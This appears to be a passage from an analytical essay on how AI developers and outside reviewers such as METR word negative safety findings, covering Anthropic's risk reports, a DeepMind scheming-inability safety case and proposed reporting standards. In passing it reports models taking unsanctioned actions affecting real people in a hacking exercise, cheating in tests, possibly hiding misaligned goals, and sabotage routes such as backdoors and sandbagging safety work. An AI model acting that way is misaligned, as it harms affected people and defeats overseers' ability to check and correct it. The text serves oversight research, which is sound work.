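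Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, made a similar argument on X. According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much", which is less certain than the company's public sentence in August.

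These explanations cover the redactions, but not why Anthropic's public sentence left out a doubt that the company had expressed in private. Admitting that the factor might exceed two would have told competitors very little about how to speed up their own research. Still, the omission doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. A writer summarizing a central estimate of just under two in a few words could easily have produced the same sentence.

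### Limits that did not carry over

A qualification can also disappear between two documents about different models. In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said that LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions it used in its tests for weapons risk, was no longer valid for ruling out a dangerous capability. Three months later, in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, it reported LAB-Bench scores below its threshold without repeating that warning.

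Anyone who read only the later card would naturally have taken those scores as evidence that the models lacked the capability. The scores couldn't support that inference if Anthropic's earlier view of the test still held. Anthropic may have had a reason to trust the test again, but readers needed to know it before relying on the scores. The omission mattered more for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4, because Anthropic gave Opus 4 its stronger protections anyway but relied on a negative finding to release Sonnet 4 without them.

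In this case the missing qualification was a limit of the test. A developer can easily leave out such a limit when it reuses the structure of its last card, because the test's name, threshold and new score fit into a table, while doubts about the test usually don't. A note beside the score would have preserved the warning.

Thresholds can change between documents too. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups create novel chemical or biological weapons. Its threshold then covered AI that could "significantly help" such groups. The Next Web reports that by August the threshold covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might now give these groups significant help, but found that the models did not meet the new threshold.

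Between February and August, Anthropic went from rejecting the possibility of significant help to accepting it, but comparing the two determinations alone would not reveal this change. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have been unable to rule out that its models met the threshold.

Anthropic disclosed the change under a separate heading near the start of the August report, and there may be good reasons for the new definition. Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable to put the scenario in which AI replaces scarce experts first, though he worries about examining only that route to a weapon. But a sentence like "Anthropic's models still do not meet the threshold for novel weapons" would omit an essential condition, and "still" would suggest that the threshold has not changed.

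### News reports and launch statements

Journalists have to compress a report like Anthropic's, which in August ran to 186 pages, and they differ in what they keep. The Next Web kept two important qualifications. It reported that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that the company's clearest evaluations had saturated and could no longer measure gains in capability, which gave readers a reason to doubt the negative finding. But a journalist working from the public report couldn't have included the doubt that appeared only in the private version.

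SiliconANGLE kept Anthropic's admission that it was less confident than before, but the same article said the speedup "is not believed to be a risk". According to METR, Anthropic's position was that the catastrophic risk was low. SiliconANGLE's wording leaves out the remaining risk, which is a serious error when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

METR's conclusions went through similar changes in November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The word "around" preserves some of the uncertainty, but the sentence omits that METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks. Progress on these is easier to measure, and METR was uncertain how well it would carry over to less clearly defined work.

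Bot Mutiny preserved much more in a summary of only a few hundred words. It included METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, the confidence interval, the results of other analyses and the restriction to well-specified tasks. It also listed what METR had not established, such as whether progress on benchmarks reflects broader ability. The summary left out the disagreement within the METR team and, by writing "METR concludes", presented the majority's view as the whole team's. Anthropic had done much the same with its staff survey, though in METR's case the minority had given its view.

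A range can also be repeated with a label that changes its meaning. Mowshowitz labelled METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times a "CI", short for confidence interval. METR had calculated an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but only for the trend in benchmark scores. The wider range was a judgement about which results would not surprise the team, based on evidence that included the redacted material. The label makes that judgement look like a statistical result, although Mowshowitz did keep the warning that the uncertainty was wide.

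OpenAI's Boaz Barak kept a qualification that could easily have been lost in a social media thread. Writing about ChatGPT agent, he left the question of biological harm as open as the system card had, though he could have called the model dangerous to justify the new safeguards or safe to reassure customers. Fortune quoted the thread and included the uncertainty in its article.

A news story or launch post that quoted only the determination in OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini that the models "do not reach the High threshold" would be accurate, but it would omit that the company also described them as "on the cusp". Anyone could discover this omission by reading the public card, unlike the omission in the factor-of-2 case.

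## How outside reviewers have judged the conclusions

Anthropic had shown METR the private report, so METR knew that Anthropic's public statement about the factor of two left out a doubt. Anthropic has also let METR review its arguments about sabotage and misalignment, and METR published those reviews in October 2025, early 2026 and October 2026.

### METR's grades

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives each major claim three grades. The first, adequacy of information, depends on whether the developer explains its evidence clearly or leaves gaps that it could easily fill. The second, analytical rigour, depends on whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer overstates its strength. The third is METR's agreement with the claim, which can rest on evidence from elsewhere, so METR can agree with a claim that the developer has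 argued badly.

Heron's makers would have a problem with information if they wrote that their monitoring catches 90% of attacks but didn't say how many they had tried. They would have a problem with rigour if they had tried only crude attacks and concluded that the monitoring would also catch subtle ones.

METR also grades the severity of each problem. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful doubt about a claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion. A critical issue probably does affect it. So a report could have twenty significant issues and METR could still agree with its conclusion. Because METR grades issues one at a time, readers can't tell from the grades whether the issues together affect the conclusion, and have to rely on METR's overall agreement to judge that.

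METR used the same scheme, with slightly different labels, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the March 2026 version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR found no critical issues in either report.

| What METR graded | Opus 4 (October 2025) | Opus 4.6 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the overall rating | Agree | Agree |
| Rigour of the overall case | Significant issues | Significant issues |
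| Information for the overall case | Significant issues | Sufficient |
| Low risk from other models in scope | Agree | Mostly agree |
| Low risk from each pathway to catastrophe | Agree on all nine | Agree on five, mostly agree on three |
| Model's inability to conceal misalignment | Mostly agree | Uncertain |

METR agreed with the overall rating both times, but by March it had more doubts about the claims supporting it. The last row compares slightly different claims. In 2025 Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and in 2026 it claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the alignment assessment.

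METR's main objection in 2025 was that a model might not need to write out simple thoughts about a misaligned goal or about being tested. Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, and the possibility only slightly reduced its confidence in the rating.

Some smaller objections were about what counts as evidence. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, because a model can be easy to trick and still be capable. It also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently.

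METR agreed in its executive summary that the risk from Opus 4 was "low", but later in the same review it agreed that the risk was "very low". Anthropic changed its rating from one of these phrases to the other in August 2026, so a reader would have had trouble telling which rating METR had endorsed in 2025.

Anthropic revised the pilot report in response to METR's comments. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The revisions improved the report, but they also meant that METR's published review covered an argument METR had helped to fix. For Opus 4.6, METR reviewed the February and March versions separately and recommends that people read the February review, which covers the report as METR first received it.

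METR had two major objections to the Opus 4.6 report. First, it thought the evidence about alignment was weak because Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth how recognising them as artificial affected the model's behaviour. Second, internal and external testing had found clearly misaligned actions, such as cheating, and the alignment assessment had missed some of the milder ones, so it might have missed others. For these reasons, METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals.

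The other objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of sixteen employees and made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks. It also tested the model's ability to hide its reasoning without training it to do so, though such training might have brought out more ability.

METR thought Anthropic should have stated that its argument against the risk of sabotage at other AI developers depends on how they use Claude. If a major developer used Claude widely, with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's, the model would have more opportunities for sabotage there, and the argument would be substantially weaker.

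METR's review of the August 2026 report was lighter than its review for Opus 4.6. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For Opus 4.6, METR had also put more than two dozen questions to Anthropic and read a draft of the company's internal critique. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the new review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. METR's agreement that the risk was "low" doesn't mean that it accepted Anthropic's arguments, because Anthropic thought they probably still supported "very low".

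### Agreement from other evidence

METR thus endorsed each overall rating while criticising the reasoning behind it, as it also did in its May review of Anthropic's claims about automated research (METR, 2026). These positions are consistent because METR had its own measurements of how long a task each model could complete and had seen material that Anthropic did not publish.

A reviewer may agree with a developer's conclusion because of what the reviewer already believed, which limits what a reader can conclude from METR's agreement with Anthropic's ratings. Suppose a reviewer's general knowledge of AI suggests a 0.5% chance that a model will contribute to a disaster, and the developer claims that the chance is below 1%. The reviewer will agree even if the developer's argument is worthless. If the reviewer's starting estimate for a later, more capable model is 5%, the same argument won't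 be enough to persuade the reviewer that the chance is below 1%. Repeated agreement with Anthropic's ratings is therefore not evidence that its methods will work when the answer is less obvious.

In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had been in public use "for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". This record is stronger evidence about ability than about sabotage, since users would probably have noticed a dramatic new ability. It therefore partly makes up for Anthropic not having established an upper limit on what the model can do.

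Anthropic's definition of sabotage covers actions that contribute to a *later* catastrophe, and its eight pathways include planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models and quietly doing poor work on safety research. A model could do any of these for weeks without causing a visible incident. The record is better evidence against cruder behaviour, such as a model repeatedly trying to copy itself out of the company.

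The record also includes only known incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the company didn't discover the January break-in until August. The break-in happened in a test, but an incident in public use could also go unnoticed for months.

The record's relevance to later models depends on how similar the models are. METR thought the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were plausibly large enough that the older model's behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one. The same reasoning applies to Opus 4.6 and its successors.

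Suppose months of clean use reduce someone's estimate of the chance that a model has a serious problem from 5% to 0.5%. They think there is an 80% chance that the next model resembles this one in the ways that matter, and if it doesn't, they return to 5%. Their estimate for the next model is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.4%. If the chance of resemblance is 50%, their estimate is 2.75%, and the clean record lowers it half as much as it did for the first model.

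Claude Mythos 5's behaviour suggests that the discount should be large for some uses. Anthropic reports that in nine of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Nobody could have predicted this from weeks of ordinary use of Opus 4.6. However, the exercise ran without the usual safeguards, so the result doesn't show that a clean record in ordinary use is a poor guide to how a similar model will behave in ordinary use.

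A new model also has no record of public use when its developer decides whether to release it. METR (2026) made its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, before the model's release, and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. An older model's record provides less evidence about a new model when the difference in capability is larger.

### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

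METR's reviewers could question Anthropic's staff, whereas Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) worked almost entirely from published documents for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a single argument, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

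DeepMind argued that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic understanding of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both. This argument rules out severe harm only if a model needs both abilities to cause it.

Barrett and colleagues looked for cases of severe harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Staff at both companies had access to an important system, and the ordinary checks failed without anyone having to hide anything.

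The CrowdStrike case is the better counterexample. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both cases were accidents, and a model trying to cause such a failure on purpose might have to hide its intention from whoever approved the change. But getting one bad update approved seems to require much less stealth than the most skilled humans have.

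DeepMind gave little support for its premise that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. It described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short argument that companies' oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled saboteurs. Stein-Perlman had found a similar gap in developers' 2025 reports, most of which didn't explain why a dangerous model would have to pass their tests.

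The reviewers also couldn't tell what the argument was meant to cover. It addressed "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom work on Search, Android and Chrome. They didn't know whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory, or whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wanted DeepMind to say what observations would invalidate the safety case, since it relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are actively trying to give them.

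These criticisms show that the published argument supports a narrower conclusion than its main claim suggests, but they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Barrett and colleagues also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for publishing its tests. They could find a weak premise because DeepMind had written its premises down. A developer that published only "we judge the risk to be low" would have given them much less to criticise.

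### Claims that outsiders can't check

Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, assessed how well outsiders could check an Anthropic system card, but did not test the models. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, private evaluations, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public.

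Simula also objects to a safeguard that reduces the models' performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. Such a safeguard could make Anthropic's results even harder to reproduce. If an outsider gets a lower score than Anthropic did, the cause might be a mistake in Anthropic's test, weaker elicitation or the safeguard.

The most serious criticism from Simula's researchers concerns how Anthropic presented bad results. The card includes the UK institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. It also reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were worse at blocking prompt injection, in which hidden instructions change what a model does, and that the handling of self-harm risks had declined. The researchers say Anthropic reported these declines quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and call this the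 clearest sign that the card made the model look better than the evidence did.

"Seven times as likely" could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, so the ratio alone doesn't show how misleading the headline was. The emphasis is a problem either way, because many readers will see only the headline. But Anthropic did publish the results, which is how Simula found them.

Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and similar limits on reproduction across the industry. It rated Anthropic above both competitors for comparing its models with others and for disclosing contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. But it noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

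Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that checking companies' claims may be the wrong place to start, because their claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to cleanly verify or disprove. For example, an auditor checking Anthropic's claim that the risk is "low" would first have to decide what "low" means. Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

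METR's reviews contain examples of the problem. Anthropic never said how often, or in what way, Opus 4.6 would have to misbehave before the company would conclude that the model had dangerous goals. METR could agree or disagree with Anthropic's interpretation, but it had no stated criterion to apply.

Narrower claims can be precise enough for outside reviewers to check, as METR did with Anthropic's summary of its own staff survey. Cotra's argument applies mainly to the broad conclusions, which are the ones most people read.

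Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, wants developers and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists with no stake in the industry could form their own views and judge whether an evaluator had done a good job. Cotra cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident as a near success. METR described its methods in an appendix but didn't publish its prompts or code.

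This standard is hard to meet when a company controls the evidence. Anthropic later redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, so readers of that assessment had to trust METR's judgement much more than Cotra would like.

### How independent the reviewers are

METR's publication terms have varied. For the October review of the misalignment section, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed only minor wording and some points of method, not their conclusions. For the November review of automated research, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. For Mythos 5.2, METR wrote a summary under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could edit the summary before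 METR approved the final text for the system card.

Anthropic didn't block the October review, but its power to do so still matters because readers don't know whether a harsher review would have appeared. METR's disclosures let readers make some allowance for this.

Anthropic observed that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research much less often than earlier models. METR at first objected that the company hadn't analysed the cause, but withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately. Because the explanation is private, the public can't assess whether it is sound.

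Private access has also exposed two weaknesses, which readers learned about because METR published them. Anthropic told METR that its scan for bad incentives in training had failed to run on 4% of environments, though a basic human review of these found nothing especially worrying. It also told METR about flaws in a test of covert sabotage, on which Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than Anthropic had reported. The weaker performance was slightly reassuring about the model, but METR became slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

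The harshest criticism of METR's role came in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators such as METR work inside AI companies, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, for several reasons:

- METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.
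- METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.
- METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth millions of dollars.
- METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR but admits to having no proof.
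- Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

The point about staff is plausible, because Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months to review one published safety case, and each of Anthropic's risk reports covers several kinds of danger.

It is harder to tell whether the social and financial ties have affected METR's findings. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic about the staff survey and about whether its models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, which a captive reviewer would be unlikely to do. But ties are more likely to influence judgements than checkable facts, and whether an issue is "significant" or "critical" is a judgement. METR found no critical issues in either report it graded, which could reflect leniency or a fair review of a risk that really was very low. Publishing more of the evidence, as Cotra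 recommends, would let others check.

Anthropic changed the terms a month after Gyges's article. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

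These terms address the objection about vetoes and should reduce METR's dependence on what Anthropic chooses to write down. They address redactions less fully and don't address social ties, which may grow stronger when evaluators share an office with the people they evaluate. Access alone also isn't enough. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

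Anthropic has also brought in other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, so the public won't have to depend on METR alone. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying Accenture, and Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. A contract with Anthropic needn't make a firm as large as Accenture dependent, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

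Gyges's objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic and other companies have pledged in a White House accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, so it would now be awkward for Anthropic to have none. But a company that chooses its own evaluators can still replace one it finds too critical.

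## Rules for wording a negative finding

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but professional standards set out how much work an auditor must do before using each phrase in a conclusion. Toxicologists and the people who run drug trials follow comparable rules. AI developers have no such rules, though researchers have proposed several reporting standards.

### What other fields require first

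Auditors distinguish two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, an auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, for example that a company's accounts are fairly presented. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and gives a negative conclusion, that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest the accounts are materially wrong.

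Someone who had never opened the accounts could truthfully write "nothing has come to our attention". But under ISRE 2400, the international standard for limited-assurance reviews of accounts, a reviewer who uses that phrase must first learn enough about the business to identify where material errors are likely, question the managers, and check whether the figures make sense together. If something looks wrong, the reviewer must investigate until they can decide whether the accounts are probably wrong. The report must also explain that a review involves much less work than an audit.

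METR's statement that it was "not aware of" agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power resembles limited assurance, because METR described where it had looked. But no standard specified how much METR had to search before writing that, and none specifies how much a developer must search before writing "we did not observe".

The US National Toxicology Program tests whether chemicals cause cancer, usually by exposing rats and mice to them for two years. It gives each experiment one of five conclusions. "Clear evidence", "some evidence" and "equivocal evidence" are for positive or uncertain results, "no evidence" of carcinogenic activity is for negative results, and "inadequate study" is for experiments too poor to show anything.

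Scientists may conclude "no evidence" only if the experiment was good enough to interpret and showed no increase in tumours from the chemical. "Inadequate study" is for experiments with limitations so serious that they can't show whether the chemical has an effect. An experiment might be inadequate if most of the animals died of an infection before tumours had time to develop. So before writing "no evidence", the scientists have to check that enough animals survived for long enough at high enough doses.

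Even then, the conclusion applies only to the species and sex tested, and the programme warns that a negative result doesn't necessarily mean a chemical is not a carcinogen. If none of the animals in a typical group of about 50 develops a tumour, the true rate could still be almost 6%.

In an AI developer's report, the label "inadequate study" would apply to the ten attempts on Heron's fifth network, where the simulation kept crashing. It would also apply to Anthropic's LAB-Bench scores for Claude Sonnet 4, if the company still believed what it had written three months earlier about the test's limits. METR in effect applied this label when it said its tasks could not put an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's abilities.

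Drug trials provide a rule for claims that a difference is too small to matter. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether a new treatment, which may be cheaper or have fewer side effects, is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. The researchers must state the largest acceptable loss of benefit, called the margin, before they see the results. They must also justify it, partly by showing from earlier trials that the existing treatment's benefit is larger than the margin. They may claim non-inferiority only if the whole confidence interval for the difference is on the acceptable side of the margin.

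Suppose the existing drug cures 80% of patients, the new one cures 78%, and the non-inferiority margin is 10 percentage points. With 300 patients on each drug, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8.5 points worse to 4.5 points better. With 50 patients on each, it runs from about 18 points worse to 14 points better. Neither trial found a significant difference, but researchers can claim non-inferiority only from the larger one, because the smaller trial's interval extends past the margin.

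Sloppy work is especially dangerous in these trials because it can make two treatments look alike. If many patients forget to take their pills, a good drug and a useless one may produce similar results. International guidelines therefore require researchers to argue that their trial could have distinguished an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Weak elicitation in AI tests similarly makes a dangerous model look safe.

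Anthropic could have applied such a rule to its uplift trial, with its limit for acceptable uplift as the margin. The trial alone would then have been inconclusive for Sonnet 4, because the uncertainty about the model's measured uplift extended past that limit.

### Reporting standards for AI tests

The most detailed proposal for AI is STREAM, a checklist that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting people in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but not uplift trials or red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour.

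| Category | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger and capability concerned, any results that would rule the capability in or out, and a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of questions, how the grading criteria were made, who or what graded the answers, and how reliable the grading was |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, safeguards active during the test, and techniques used to get the best performance |
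| Model performance | Typical or maximum scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Human scores and how they were obtained, or a reason for having none and another comparison |
| Interpretation | Conclusion and its link to the evidence, what would have falsified it, forecasts, time allowed for interpretation, and notable disagreements |

The checklist has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives. For example, a test graded by people has different grading criteria from one graded by a model. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23.

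In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored each criterion separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object before finalising the scores.

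Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. No single report came close to combining the best practices of all three. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its lab-protocol test, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form biology questions. The best-documented test in the Claude 4 report reached 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report reached 5 of 19.

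No report met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete description of what would have falsified its conclusions. The last two omissions are the most serious for a negative finding, because without that information readers cannot tell whether better testing or a higher score would have changed the finding.

Reed and colleagues show how one missing detail can hide an increase in ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version that requires identifying every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the single-answer format, but not that this format might be too easy to separate the models.

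They also added human scores to Google DeepMind's results, which had none. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. On one of the six, though, the experts had taken a harder version of the test than the model had.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have been trying to comply with it. They were also among the most detailed reports available, and other developers had published too little for a useful comparison. A developer can document a bad test thoroughly, so a high score wouldn't make a conclusion correct, but it would let outsiders see that the test was bad.

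STREAM barely covers who did the testing and under what pressures. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report include this context. An audit card describes the auditors, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The auditors must also state their assumptions and limitations and justify their choices.

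The researchers scored 20 existing reports from 0 to 2 on each feature. The average score was 1.25 for describing what was evaluated, but 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. These scores measure disclosure rather than quality. A report that had no outside review would get full marks for that feature if the auditors disclosed this and explained why.

Access matters for a null result because a tester who has two days with a heavily filtered model is likely to miss things. Audit cards also include *obsolescence criteria*, which are changes that would make a finding out of date, such as further training or new tools. Developers that write "we did not observe X" rarely say how long the statement should be trusted.

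### Matching the claim to the evidence

In May 2026, Oxford researchers proposed a rule that would limit what authors may conclude from evidence they can't share. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, should require authors to list every frontier safety claim they make. The list would cover claims that a model doesn't cross a threshold, that it lacks a concerning capability, that safeguards are adequate, that testing was sufficient or that the remaining risk is low.

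They describe five common kinds of claim and the material that a reviewer would need to check each.

| Kind of claim | Example | Material needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging method, model version and scoring rules |
| Alignment | Training cuts toxic answers by 80% | Training setup, reward model, evaluation software and the original model |
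| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no weapons uplift above the threshold | Test protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, and the scope of the tests |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreaks, the principles used in training, scoring rules and the model version |
| Risk rating | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications and scoring criteria |

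The red-team summary is a null result. A reviewer with everything on its list would know what the testers did, but not necessarily how likely they were to notice an uplift. The proposal partly makes up for this by requiring a scope statement for each claim, which would have to cover the version tested, the test environment, the tools and monitoring in place, and the remaining uncertainty, including errors by automated judges and the effects of evaluation awareness.

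Vishwarupe and colleagues would then have authors put each claim in one of three tiers, which they call "right-scaling" the claim. If the authors publish everything needed to rerun the test, the claim gets full weight. If publishing the material would be dangerous but a confidential panel can examine it, the claim gets strong but qualified support. If even a panel can't see it, the authors may mention the result as context but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe to release.

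The tiers work like the auditor's two levels of assurance, because a team that can't do or share the work has to use a weaker phrase. But the rule would apply only to papers submitted to the conference, not to system cards, where developers publish most of their negative findings.

Filling in every field doesn't guarantee clear wording. In an invented example from the paper, training "reduces" a model's refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase.

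### One sentence rewritten

Heron's makers could use these standards to improve the sentence "We did not observe Heron completing an attack on a waterworks." They already have most of the facts. Suppose they also test their automated grader by staging twenty successful attacks themselves, and it recognises eighteen. Suppose too that they had trained the tested version of Heron not to refuse. They could then write:

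> Heron did not cut off the water supply in any of 40 attempts, ten on each of four simulated waterworks networks. It worked alone with a command line, and we had trained this version not to refuse. We discarded ten attempts on a fifth network because the simulation crashed. Our grader recognised 18 of 20 staged attacks, so we estimate its sensitivity at 90%. Heron's true success rate on networks like these could be as high as 8% if the attempts were independent, or about 53% if attempts on the same network always end the same way. Heron completed 12 of 15 single steps. We did not test it with a human partner, train it further in hacking, or check whether it recognised the exercises as tests. These results do not show that a novice using Heron would fail.

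The 8% is the usual bound when every attempt fails, 7.2%, divided by the grader's sensitivity of 0.9. The original sentence hid the wide gap between 8% and 53%. The makers could close it by testing more networks. With the same grader, 66 failed attempts, each on a different network, would give a single bound of 5%.

The 90% covers only the grader, not how often a capable model would fail because it had poor tools. To estimate that, the staff would need a positive control, such as a model already known to carry out such attacks. If that model also failed on all four networks, "inadequate study" would be the right description.

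Under STREAM, the staff should state what result would have falsified their conclusion and whether they decided this before the test. If they didn't, they can't fix that afterwards and can only admit it. They can still add an expiry condition, such as a promise to repeat the exercises if they give Heron new tools.

A paragraph this long won't fit in a launch post. A shorter version could read: "Working alone, Heron completed no attacks in 40 attempts on four simulated networks. We did not test novices using it." This omits the error range but keeps the qualification about novices, which matters most because the threshold concerns people with basic technical skills.

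### What the law requires

Neither California nor the European Union prescribes wording for a negative finding, but California's SB 53 prohibits some misleading statements. A frontier developer may not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

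The prohibition doesn't apply to a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". The exception would not protect a developer that sincerely believed a claim but had no reasonable basis for it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added this exception during the bill's passage and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

The word "misleading" matters for null results because a literally true sentence can mislead. A court might well find the statement "we did not observe any attacks" misleading if the developer knew that its monitor could not detect them. It would be harder to decide whether a sincere summary is misleading because it omits an error range, and the law contains no guidance on that question.

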